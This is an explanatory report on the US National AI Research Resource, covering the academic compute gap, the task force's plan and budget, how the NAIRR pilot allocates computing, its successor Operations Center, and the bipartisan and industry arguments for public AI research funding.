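# Bipartisan support for the National AI Research Resource and public AI research funding

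## What is the National AI Research Resource, and why was it proposed?

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a United States government programme that gives researchers outside large companies access to computing power, data, AI models and training. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds most US academic computer science, has run a trial version, the NAIRR pilot, with other agencies and companies since January 2024. Congress commissioned a plan for the resource in a 2020 law but has not yet passed the CREATE AI Act, a bill that would establish the programme in law.

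NAIRR resembles a national telescope or supercomputing centre. The public pays for equipment that few universities could buy alone, and scientists apply for time on it. Unlike a regulator, NAIRR cannot license, inspect or restrict AI systems, and unlike a state AI laboratory, it does not employ scientists to build the government's own models. Its backers proposed it because much of AI research had come to depend on equipment that companies owned.

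### Compute and what it costs

Compute is the processing power used to train, run or study AI models. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Researchers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. The A100, a data-centre GPU common in universities, runs at about 310 trillion FLOP per second and cost $19,000 in 2024, according to *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024). At that speed, one A100 would complete roughly 27 billion billion operations in a day.

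Training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues reported in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that the compute used to train machine-learning models had doubled every six months on average since the early 2010s. Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip technology, implies a doubling about every two years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips and running them for longer, and the cost of training a widely used model passed tens of millions of dollars. Even BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that researchers now consider small, could cost too much for a university project to train from scratch.

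### Measuring the compute gap

The compute gap is the difference between the compute available to academic researchers and that available to large AI companies. To measure it, Besiroglu and colleagues started from a database of about 650 notable machine-learning models, which had advanced the state of the art, had historical importance or ranked among the most cited work of their period. They left out models that were notable only for wide use, because companies already have customers and would have dominated that category. They labelled a model "large-scale" if its training compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced around 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, industry-only teams produced 81%.

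The threshold in this method moves with the field, so the figures describe relative position. Academics could have trained a bigger model every year and still dropped down the ranking. For the very largest models, the gap is also wide in absolute terms. Of 23 models released in 2022 with more than a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns during training), industry laboratories working alone produced 16 and academic institutions working alone produced one. The largest self-supervised model from an academically led team, a protein model called ProtT5-XXL, ran on supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory but used less than 1% as much compute as industry's largest.

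The same researchers compared the hardware reported in 2021 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Groups with industry members used hardware five times more powerful than other groups did, and around 30% of the industry teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics. The comparison uses the machines' theoretical peak speed and doesn't account for how long each team could keep them.

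It is harder to say how much of this reflects a lack of resources. Besiroglu and colleagues gave three reasons of that kind. Universities lack money, engineers who can run large clusters, and their own data centres like those of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Their fourth reason is that academics ask a wider range of questions, many of which need little hardware. They also searched the abstracts of some 1.2 million papers in 25 sub-fields and found that a 10% rise in words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by academic-only teams. This correlation is equally consistent with academics being unable to afford a topic and with their preferring another one.

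In April 2024 Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions in several countries about the computing resources they had. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing (renting machines from a company such as Amazon). Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at three out of five or lower. Some waited two or three days for a machine, and 41% could not link several machines for one job.

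The sample was small, and the researchers recruited it through social media, word of mouth and academic chat channels, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. A cloud budget of zero can also reflect a decision to buy hardware rather than a lack of money. A machine with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own, while reserving one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000, so a university that could choose would buy the machine.

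The researchers then tested what such equipment could do. Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, had originally taken 64 GPUs three days to train. On four A100s, the job would take 41 days with ordinary settings, or 18 days with the best combination of known efficiency methods, which is slow but manageable for an academic group. A version with 6.9 billion parameters would take an estimated 170 days on the same four chips, too long for a doctoral student to spend on one experiment. In 2024, academics could therefore train small models, but the gap in computing power left them far from being able to train anything near a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time).

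Later measurements show academics gaining computing power but falling further behind the frontier. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), which covers papers on language processing, the median reported GPU capacity rose from about 91 trillion FLOP per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. The 2025 figure is almost exactly the speed of four A100s, which agrees well with the survey. Only 11.7% of the 2025 papers with a GPU count used nine or more. The true figure for academics is uncertain because industry papers had higher medians and just under half of all papers that year stated both the model and the number of their GPUs. The median grew fourteenfold in five years, but the training compute of notable models grew much faster. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, put its doubling time at roughly five months, which amounts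 to about a four thousandfold increase over five years. They reported that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and the research group Epoch AI found none that originated in academia.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that the number of GPUs at an institution correlated only modestly with citations, while total processing speed correlated more strongly. Institutions with fast machines also tend to have money, staff and reputation, so citation counts can't show how much hardware itself contributes to influence.

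The second gap is between universities. Allen and Taufer compared computing research budgets at 146 leading research universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that get special help from NSF because they win little federal research money, and $14.9 million in the other states. Shared national computers have not evened this out. About 71% of their users between 2014 and 2023 came from the leading research universities.

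### Why the gap matters

*Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) reports on an NSF workshop held in May 2024, where AI researchers and computing specialists discussed the shortage of computing resources. They said that academics choose questions that fit the machines they have, graduate students spend their time repairing clusters, and professors take part-time posts in companies to get better equipment, often on terms that forbid them to publish. The participants, who would themselves benefit from more national investment, judged it insufficient, but they conceded that much innovative academic work needs only small or medium amounts of compute.

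The more important loss for AI safety is independent scrutiny. In a sample of 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new models, academic teams released their code about 81% of the time. Using a statistical model, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated a rate of about 49% for all-industry teams. They argued that outsiders, especially tenured professors, can publish findings that a company would rather keep quiet. To study how a large model fails, a researcher needs either the model itself or enough compute to build a similar one.

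Whether extra compute serves that purpose depends on how people use it. Capabilities research mainly makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. Safety research aims to understand, test for and prevent harmful behaviour or misuse of AI systems. Both can use the same GPUs, and some projects are hard to classify. For example, a method that halves the cost of training a model helps both a student who wants to study the model's flaws and a company that wants to build a larger one.

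The term "no-regret" recurs in arguments about public AI funding. It describes a policy said to be worth its cost whether or not dangerous AI capabilities arrive. Public compute plausibly qualifies, because trained students and independent tests of AI models are valuable in either case. The claim weakens if public compute also brings dangerous capabilities closer, because the policy would then do harm in the scenario it is supposed to guard against.

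### From a commission to a plan

The idea reached Congress partly through the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise on AI and national security. The commission recommended a national research resource in 2020 and again in its final report of March 2021. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect in January 2021, required NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a task force. The task force would decide whether such a resource was feasible and advisable and, if so, draw up a plan covering ownership, security, privacy and long-term funding.

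The task force started work in June 2021 with 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organisations. Over the next year and a half, it held 11 public meetings and made two formal requests for public comment, according to NSF. Some members came from institutions with a stake in the outcome. One was a vice-president of Google Cloud, which sells the kind of service the resource would buy, and another directed a university supercomputing centre of the kind that would host its machines. The White House announced the finished plan on 24 January 2023 in *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023).

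### What the task force proposed

The NAIRR Task Force's *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023) set four goals for the resource: to spur innovation, increase the diversity of talent, improve capacity and advance trustworthy AI. It argued for the resource by citing competition with China and the movement of talent from universities to companies, as well as fairness between institutions. It lists safety among several fields that would benefit, along with auditing, testing and bias reduction.

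The task force modeled the resource's structure on the way federal agencies share the country's synchrotrons, neutron sources and high-magnetic-field laboratories, where one agency looks after the core facility and others pay for the experimental stations around it. A majority of the task force, though not every member, chose NSF as the home agency. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction. A small federal office would supervise an independent, non-governmental operator, which would run a single web portal. Universities, federal laboratories and cloud companies would own the computers and compete for contracts to supply them.

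Researchers and students at US universities would be the main users, along with non-profit organisations, government bodies, and start-ups and small businesses that already held certain federal grants. Other companies could have limited access for work in the public interest. A teacher could fill in a short form and get about $1,000 worth of computing for a class within two weeks, while a panel of experts would review requests for large projects each quarter. Agencies could also attach computing credits to their research grants. Users would complete annual training on privacy and civil rights, and sensitive data would sit in a separate secure zone. The access tracks differ by request size and funding agency, and none sets computing aside for safety research.

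In its first phase, the system would give 50,000 people 1,000 hours each on a machine with four GPUs. It could instead serve half as many people and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Capacity would later triple. The plan also called for at least one supercomputer able to train a model with a trillion parameters. According to the task force, Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had each built larger models in 2021. The design favoured broad access, and would have left academics a few years behind the frontier even if it had been built on schedule. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly found that efforts to increase access to compute would help but were unlikely to do much about the worldwide divide in AI research and development.

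The task force estimated that the resource would cost about $2.6 billion over six years. Of this, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and other resources, $370 million for the operator and $30 million for outside evaluation. Because AI hardware quickly becomes outdated, the government would commit $750 million to new equipment and services every two years and retire each purchase after six years. The task force based its estimate on one agency's spending between 2016 and 2021, adjusted for unmet demand, which came to about $53 million per 1,000 users. At that rate, $2.25 billion would cover some 42,000 people, far fewer than the 150,000 the system was eventually meant to serve, so the plan depended on cheaper hardware, users who needed fewer resources, or both.

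An hour on a GPU, like a night on a telescope, goes to one user at a time, so someone has to decide who gets it. But unlike a telescope, which is useful only for astronomy and lasts for decades, compute serves almost any purpose and loses its value in a few years. It is also sold on the open market, so the government can rent what it does not want to build. A public computing resource needs steady funding for as long as it runs.

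Congress had to pass two kinds of law to provide that money. An authorization creates a programme or permits spending on it, and an appropriation supplies the money for a given year. The task force asked for both in 2023 and attached draft text for the authorization.

### The launch of the pilot

The task force had also suggested a quicker option, which was to open existing machines, software and datasets to AI researchers under temporary management while the permanent system was being built. President Biden took up this option in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023, which gave NSF 90 days to start a pilot. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, NSF had to rely on what other agencies already owned and what companies would contribute. It opened the NAIRR pilot on 24 January 2024, a year after the task force published its plan. The plan called for the pilot to wind down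 once the full resource was running in its second year.

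## What does the pilot provide, and who gets it?

The NAIRR pilot gives researchers free use, for a limited time, of machines, datasets and AI models that federal agencies, universities and companies already run. Researchers apply for these resources through a shared system, and the pilot has no computers of its own.

### What agencies and companies contribute

NSF counts 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies, non-profits and foundations as partners. The main public contribution is time on federally funded supercomputers, most of them at university centres in Illinois, Texas, Indiana, Pittsburgh and San Diego. The Department of Energy added time on Summit, a very large machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and on a collection of experimental AI chips at Argonne National Laboratory. Most of the other agencies supply data or advice. For example, the Department of Agriculture offered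 its 2022 farm census, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology advises on testing and risk management.

The largest company pledges came from NVIDIA, which makes most of the GPUs in the pilot's machines, and Microsoft. NVIDIA promised $30 million, including $24 million in time on its DGX Cloud, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Together they account for nearly nine tenths of the roughly $57 million in pledges to which NSF attaches a dollar value. Other donors specified quantities instead of dollar amounts. Amazon offered cloud credits for at least 20 projects, and NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, would give one million hours on H100s, the NVIDIA chips that followed the A100.

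Companies that develop AI models offered narrower help. OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society, and up to $250,000 more for historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions. Anthropic offered its Claude model to 10 researchers working on climate change. Meta offered to work with researchers on Llama, a family of open-weight models, whose trained parameters outsiders can download, inspect and change.

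Pledged resources aren't always available when researchers request them. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a training session for applicants, listed the NVIDIA, Amazon and Google clouds as "on pause" in September 2025. All three were still on pause in January 2026, according to *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026). The donations may have run out. Resources could leave the pilot once projects had claimed them, according to the 2024 call for proposals in *NAIRR Program*, from Argonne's computing centre, ALCF.

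Donated computing also costs the public money. Smith (2024), in *California Supercomputer Center Receives NSF Grant*, reported that NSF was paying the San Diego Supercomputer Center to give technical support to research groups using cloud computing donated by NVIDIA.

### How a researcher applies

The groups the task force named as users, from university researchers to start-ups with federal grants, can apply at any time through the pilot's website. The work must involve AI, and everyone on the project must belong to an eligible organisation physically based in the United States. Only a few of the machines are restricted to US citizens.

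The proposal is at most three pages long. It sets out the scientific goal, a calculation of the computing and storage needed, the technical help the team expects to need, and the team's experience. At least two reviewers read each proposal, in rounds about once a month. They judge whether the project fits the pilot's priorities, uses a feasible method, and needs the pilot's resources, and whether the team could start at once.

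A second committee then matches the approved projects to machines. Every organisation that supplies a resource, including the companies, has a representative on the committee, which can change the amount or the machine that a team asked for. Successful applicants hear within three months, and setting up their accounts takes another one to three weeks. Under the 2024 call, anyone who applied by the 15th was due a decision by the end of the month, so the wait appears to have grown.

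Michael and Middelkoop used anonymised requests to show applicants what reviewers want. In one they rated excellent, a team planned to build a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can adapt), test it on new data and look for more efficient designs, which would take about 200 training runs. The team cited its own recent paper to show that one run took roughly 500 hours on a single A100 GPU and about half as long on an H100. The team asked for 50,000 GPU-hours on Anvil, a machine at Purdue University, and 25,000 hours on Voyager, a San Diego machine with Intel's AI chips. An academic with four GPUs, the typical number in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues, would have to run them non-stop for 17 months to provide 50,000 GPU-hours.

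Some requests involve no supercomputer. Another team wanted to add a language model to its online data service, which had about a million users a month. It asked for $16,000 worth of access to OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year, based on an estimate of 50 million tokens (fragments of words) going into the model each month and 75 million coming out. Michael and Middelkoop also rated this request excellent.

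They were more critical of a robotics-style project that requested 18,000 hours on machines with four A100s each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. As evidence, the team cited earlier experiments that had used between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours. The team did not explain how many such experiments it planned to run, so a reviewer could not work out the total from the earlier usage.

This way of judging proposals suits teams that have already done something similar. AI researchers at the 2024 NSF workshop complained about this. Gil and Jha reported that the AI research that most needs large machines is often exploratory, so its computing needs are hard to predict in a proposal. Participants also worried about queuing for a shared machine close to a conference deadline. The pilot has since added a start-up option that addresses part of the complaint. A team fills in a form, gets an answer within two weeks, and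 can use one resource for up to three months to measure what its full project would need.

Full awards last up to twelve months. The pilot publishes the lead researcher's name, the project's abstract and the resources awarded on its website. Teams must file progress reports and a final report and make their results openly available.

Doctoral students at the University of Utah got access this way to DeltaAI, a supercomputer in Illinois with 456 H100-class GPUs. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), which runs the machine, described their project as an evaluation of compressed language models. Compression shrinks a trained model, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A compressed model can score nearly as well as the original on a standard test and still behave worse in ways the test doesn't measure, so the students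 checked its reliability, robustness and trustworthiness as well as its accuracy. This kind of work mostly involves running existing models many times, which can be done slowly on four GPUs under a desk. The pilot let the students test larger models, or more of them, in the time they had.

Reviewers now judge proposals against different priorities. The focus areas in the 2024 call included "AI safety, reliability, security, and privacy", cancer treatment, farming and climate. By September 2025, after the change of administration, the list no longer included safety or climate by name. The new priorities included AI for scientific discovery, automation and open-source tools, and the closest to safety was "interpretability, security and trust". Projects outside the list can still win awards, but they have lower priority. A later section covers how many of the pilot's projects concern safety.

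### Classrooms and sensitive data

Teachers apply through a separate track, NAIRR Classroom, which covers undergraduate and graduate courses and shorter training. Reviewers consider whether the course is ready and whether someone at the university will help the students, because the pilot's staff cannot act as teaching assistants for every class. One sample request covered 150 students for 18 weeks. Each student would spend six hours a week in online notebooks (web pages for writing and running code) and a total of 20 hours on a final project with a GPU. The whole class would use 3,000 GPU-hours, a small fraction of the research award described above.

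NAIRR Secure, led by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, supports research on data that cannot be shared openly, such as patient records. Researchers work where the data is held, inside a protected system that controls what they can take out, whereas ordinary projects move their data to whichever machine has room. The companies involved include Datavant, which offered $2.6 million worth of tools for linking medical records without revealing whose they are, and Palantir, which offered use of its software at the National Institutes of Health. NAIRR Secure is more experimental than the other parts of the pilot, and NSF describes its purpose as exploring what secure systems can do.

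A newer option, the Deep Partnership, pairs a research team with a company or non-profit that takes part in the work. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, describes one with Indiana University in *Two Years In*, to build tools that remove identifying details from medical text. Each partner sets its own subjects, deadlines and conditions, so the research team gives up some of its freedom in return for expert help.

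### How much computing there is

The earliest careful estimate of the pilot's size is in *The NAIRR Pilot* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The paper puts the combined processing speed of the six federally funded systems available in April 2024 at about 3.77 billion billion FLOP per second, equal to some 5,000 H100s. Meta had said it would buy 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

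Even this figure overstated the computing power available through the pilot. Summit accounted for 87.5% of the total, and its operators planned to shut it down in October 2024. A project could use Summit only if it needed at least a fifth of the machine, which ruled out most academic work. The other five systems together equalled about 625 H100s. CSET also assumed that every chip always ran at full speed, which never happens. The same machines served physicists, chemists and other scientists.

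Newer machines have since replaced part of the lost capacity. The federally funded systems that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 had 1,360 H100-class GPUs and about 900 A100s. An A100 is two fifths as fast as an H100, so these were equivalent to roughly 1,700 H100s, excluding older and more specialised chips. The pilot therefore had nearly three times the capacity that CSET's figures imply without Summit, but about a third of the total when Summit is included.

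Unmet demand is harder to measure. By about the middle of 2025, researchers had submitted more than 600 requests and the pilot had approved around 350 projects. Some of the remaining requests were probably still under review, and others failed because of poor calculations or ignored instructions, so the rejection rate alone is weak evidence of a shortage. It also leaves out everyone who never applied. The workshop participants said many AI researchers did not know which national resources existed, or were uncomfortable competing for them.

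### How many people have used it

The published counts differ because they come from different months and measure different things. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) gives the starting figure, for May 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), a call for bids to run the permanent programme, gives a figure for the first 18 months. Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the San Diego centre's announcement that it had won that competition, gives the latest figure.

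| Date | Count | What it includes | Spread | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 35 | First research projects | Not stated | Department of Energy |
| Mid-2025 | Over 400 | Research teams and educators | 48 states | NSF |
| 2026, before September | More than 600 | Research projects, with 6,000 students counted separately | 50 states, Washington, D.C. and Puerto Rico | NSF |
| September 2026 | Over 800 | Research projects, with "thousands" of innovators and students counted separately | Nationwide | NSF |
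| September 2026 | About 900 | Research teams and educators | 50 states | Bruch |

The last two figures agree if about a hundred of the 900 awards went to teachers, but that is a guess. A research team can hold several projects at once, so the number of teams may differ from the number of projects. Allen and Taufer also used the 900 figure in November 2026.

On either count, the pilot roughly doubled between mid-2025 and September 2026. If the 500 or so teams and educators who joined in that time shared all the newer federal chips equally, each would have the equivalent of three or four H100s for a year. The real share is smaller because other scientists use the same machines. The pilot is also much smaller than the resource that the NAIRR Task Force designed. Even if every team had ten people, the pilot would have reached 9,000 people in two and a half years, while the task force planned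 for 50,000 in the first phase alone. Classroom use was also well below what was offered. Vocareum, an education company, pledged online notebooks for 20,000 students, while NSF counted 6,000 students.

One award is enough to put a state on the list, so the spread across states may overstate how evenly the awards are distributed. Nobody has published a comparable breakdown of the pilot's users by type of university. The nearest evidence is Allen and Taufer's finding that, before the pilot began, the leading research universities supplied most users of the national academic supercomputers and took roughly three quarters of the computing time. The pilot runs largely on the same kind of machines and asks applicants for the same kind of proposal, so its awards are probably spread similarly. The start-up and classroom options are most likely to reach other institutions.

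### What is replacing the pilot

The pilot was due to end in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF kept it open and looked for an organisation to run a permanent version. On 1 September 2026 it announced the NAIRR Operations Center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will lead with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The award is worth $35 million over five years. The universities that host the two centres each had a member on the task force that planned the resource. The Texas member, Dan Stanzione, still directs the Texas centre.

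The Operations Center will build a new website where researchers can find and request every resource. It will also help them use what they get, run training and coordinate the agencies and companies that contribute. Within a year, it must replace the pilot's website and give NSF a plan for handling applications and user support. NSF expects the whole handover to take two years. It will then review the center's performance, and it may renew the five-year award for another five years. The center must also set up a forum of users who elect their own chair, which gives researchers a formal way to complain about the service.

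NSF barred the Operations Center from using the money to buy or run the computers that researchers use, carry out its own research, or hold competitions to choose which resources join NAIRR. The center will get $7 million a year and no computing budget, while the task force budgeted about $62 million a year for the operator alone and far more for computing. The center makes the pilot's way of working permanent, but any growth in capacity has to come from other programmes or donors.

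The terms of the award also affect how the center will measure success. NSF asked for measures tied to the programme's four goals, one of which is to advance "AI interpretability, security, and trust". It suggested measures including patents, start-up companies, jobs and the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. None of these would show whether AI systems had become easier to understand or safer to use.

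More computing may come through the State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, a $100 million programme that NSF announced on 4 August 2026. The hubs will be partnerships between state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. They are meant to give researchers and students in a region access to computing and data, and to train people to use them. NSF presented the programme as a response to *Science: A New Golden Age*, a July 2026 report by Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Operations Center will coordinate with the hubs, but the two have separate budgets. Regions with a willing state government or a rich local donor can form these partnerships more easily, so the hubs could widen the differences between universities as well as narrow them.

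Funding is also nearing its end for ACCESS, the older NSF system through which academics in every field apply for time on national supercomputers, including some of the machines in the pilot. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions and, like NAIRR, offers small awards quickly and large ones after a competitive review. Allen and Taufer reported that its current NSF award is due to end in 2027. The supercomputers would still exist without ACCESS, and NSF could renew the award or fund a successor. But the Operations Center's plan for handling applications is not due until September 2027, and NAIRR accepts only projects with an AI component, so a chemist who runs conventional simulations could not simply move from ACCESS to NAIRR.

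### Does the pilot tie researchers to its donors?

When the task force asked for public comment in 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research institutes that study technology's effects on society, objected that a public resource built on commercial clouds would strengthen the large companies that already dominate AI. Researchers who will need more credits from a company have a reason not to publish results that embarrass it. A laboratory that writes its software for one cloud will also find it expensive to leave. The dependence existed before the pilot. Gil and Jha's participants said that academics already relied on the industry's goodwill for cloud computing, software services and open models.

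Supporters reply that public supercomputers supply part of the capacity, and that donations allowed the pilot to start without money from Congress. The first point holds up well for raw computing, although it depends on how one measures the public and private shares. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, put NSF's investment by mid-2025 at $30 million and industry's in-kind contributions (donations of computing time, credits, models or staff help instead of cash) at $80 million a year. Those figures understate the public share, because NSF built the pilot largely on supercomputers it was already funding, and $30 million is too small to include what they cost.

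Hours of computing are a better guide. Voltage Park's gift of one million H100 hours is among the largest from any company, and the 1,360 H100-class GPUs in the federally funded systems could supply as many hours in about a month. The pilot also kept adding projects while three of its best-known commercial clouds were paused. Researchers can therefore avoid cloud companies, but hardly any can avoid NVIDIA, because most of the public machines also use its chips.

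The claim that donations made the pilot possible is weaker. The first 35 projects received time on advanced computers in spring 2024, when the pilot's resources were the federally funded systems that CSET measured. The general call for proposals began to include company resources on 6 May, the day the Department of Energy announced the first 35 awards. NSF could have opened a smaller pilot without donors. The companies added extra cloud capacity, teaching tools and access to models that no public machine could supply.

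The objection is strongest for that last contribution. Applicants who request only government-funded resources can ask the pilot to hide their proposals from the companies on the matching committee. This protects someone who studies Llama or another open-weight model on a public supercomputer, but not someone who wants to test a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Only the developer can provide access to a closed model, so it will know who is asking and why. This kind of access also rules out research that requires the model itself, as Gil and Jha noted. OpenAI's offer of credits for safety research helps with the cost of such tests, but OpenAI still decides which models outsiders can use and on what terms, and the Operations Center has neither the money nor the authority to change that.

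## Who supports public AI research funding, and for what reasons?

Public AI research funding has support from Republicans and Democrats, universities, chip makers, software companies, groups that fear humans will lose control of AI, and investors who oppose most rules on AI development. Some of these supporters endorse the CREATE AI Act by name, while others want public computing under a different agency, or simply more government money for research on AI's risks.

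### The sponsors in Congress

Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the latest Senate version of the bill on 29 April 2026 and gave their reasons in *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2026). Young, a Republican from Indiana, began by saying that the United States "cannot cede leadership in AI development to China". Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, said the resource would serve the goals of President Trump's AI Action Plan and help universities in his state do more AI research. Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, wanted to give more people the tools for advanced research, with safeguards to "rein in its potential harms". Cory Booker, a Democrat from New Jersey, said that high costs had pushed too many researchers aside and that he wanted a field that "isn't shaped only by a small number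 of large companies".

FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource* contrasted Heinrich's emphasis on access with Young's emphasis on national security. The difference is small, since Young also promised advances in AI safety and Heinrich also wanted to keep the country's competitive edge.

The House sponsors' reasons don't divide neatly by party either. Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, argued that access to data and compute would strengthen "global competitiveness in trustworthy AI", according to ExecutiveGov. He and Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, also stressed the low cost. The Computing Research Association reported in *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) that the sponsors expected donations from companies and agencies to make the programme work without a "massive new federal expenditure". Anna Eshoo, the California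 Democrat who sponsored the original House bill, had emphasised the dangers of AI more. At an October 2023 event described in Stanford HAI's *Legislation Will Bolster Public Sector AI Research*, she said that AI held great promise but also presented "peril".

Party differences are easier to see in the Senate offices' summaries of the bill. Young's office listed four goals, as did Sen. Martin Heinrich's office in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation to Expand Access*, and three of them roughly match. The remaining goal was AI tools for the American workforce in Young's list and the testing, benchmarking and evaluation of AI systems in Heinrich's. Heinrich's office also said that wider access should include groups underrepresented in science and engineering, which Young's office did not mention. The Republican majority's summary in the House Science Committee's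 *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026) covers participation, innovation and the ability to develop and test advanced systems, but not safety. The bill has enough purposes that each office can emphasise the ones its own voters like.

### The Trump administration

President Trump revoked the Biden order that had started the pilot, but an NSF spokesman told FedScoop in 2025 that the pilot was still running. In July 2025, the administration included NAIRR in its AI Action Plan, even as it proposed cuts to NSF's budget.

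In the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), available in full in AGORA's database of AI policy documents, the administration included NAIRR among its measures to encourage open-source and open-weight models. It reasoned that academics often need a model's weights and training data to run rigorous experiments, and that universities and start-ups cannot afford the long contracts large cloud companies often require. It proposed forming more partnerships with technology companies through the pilot and setting up a "lean and sustainable" organisation to run NAIRR.

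The administration also wanted NAIRR to help create a financial market for compute. Buyers could then pay a spot price for immediate use or fix a price in advance, as they do with other commodities. A year later, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* credited NSF with substantial progress on access to NAIRR but found none on the compute market.

In a separate section of the plan, the administration called for safety research on interpretability (explaining why a model produces a given output), on controlling AI systems, and on making them resistant to attack. It assigned this work to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, working with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government office that evaluates AI models. Its main reason was that military commanders cannot rely on unpredictable systems when lives are at stake. The administration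 also backs public compute, but the plan does not reserve any of NAIRR's compute for safety research.

### Companies and universities

The technology industry has supported the bill for years while changing its arguments. TechNet, an association of technology companies, organised two letters to Congress. TechNet (2023) argued that NAIRR would lower the cost of entering AI for "more diverse students and entrepreneurs", and TechNet (2024) argued that it would "spread innovation beyond Silicon Valley". Both letters also cited competition with China. By April 2026, TechNet's president, Linda Moore, was talking about safe and trustworthy AI and long-term American leadership. Because lobbyists choose arguments to suit their audience, these statements are better evidence of companies' support for NAIRR than of their reasons.

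Companies also expect different things from the programme. In partner statements that NSF published at the pilot's launch, Anthropic said the pilot would help develop trustworthy AI, while Cerebras, a chip company, hoped it would "radically accelerate" scientific AI research. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, described NAIRR in 2026 as a hub where companies and public bodies could share compute and data. SeedAI, a non-profit that also endorsed the bill, wanted to remove bottlenecks for established businesses as well as students and start-ups, a much wider group than the NAIRR Task Force had in mind.

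Universities have the most direct interest because their staff would use the resource. Indiana University endorsed the bill, arguing that broader access speeds up innovation. In *National AI Research Resource*, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which helped develop the idea, based its case on the compute gap.

Academics have also used the security argument. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs a centre for responsible AI at New York University, told a House hearing that without NAIRR, "We simply cannot compete against China", according to NYU's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. Republican sponsors were already making the same argument.

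### Supporters who expect severe danger

The AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, makes the most explicit safety argument of the bill's 2026 endorsers. Its executive director, Daniel Colson, said in endorsements published by Sen. Todd Young's office that NAIRR would provide more resources for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. He said this work was needed to prevent "the loss of control" over extremely capable systems. He also called independent testing of AI models a matter of national security and public safety.

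The Center for AI Policy, another advocacy group, based its support on the different incentives of companies and universities. It argued in *A Potential Force Multiplier for AI Research Investments* that companies can afford to study how AI systems reach decisions but have more reason to work on new products, while universities have better incentives but lack the hardware. The group warned of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and asked the administration to make explainability a priority in NAIRR. It also said that better explanations would help developers build more capable systems, so the research would serve economic competition as well as safety.

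Anthropic, an AI company that donates model access to the pilot, cited both safety and cost. Its co-founder Jack Clark told the House Science Committee in February 2024 that existing systems did not pose catastrophic risks but that future ones might (Clark, 2024, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). He endorsed the CREATE AI Act and asked for large amounts of compute to study the safety of large AI systems. He estimated that training a frontier model cost between $1 million and $5 million in 2020 and between $50 million and $100 million by 2022 and 2023. Universities could not keep up with that rise on ordinary grants.

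Clark also explained why company donations would not be enough. Every query an outside researcher sends to a model costs the company money, and its staff must spend time teaching the researcher to use the model well. The company must also choose among projects, and Clark admitted that Anthropic did not know whether the ones it favoured were the best use of its models. A public programme could bring scientists together to set those priorities.

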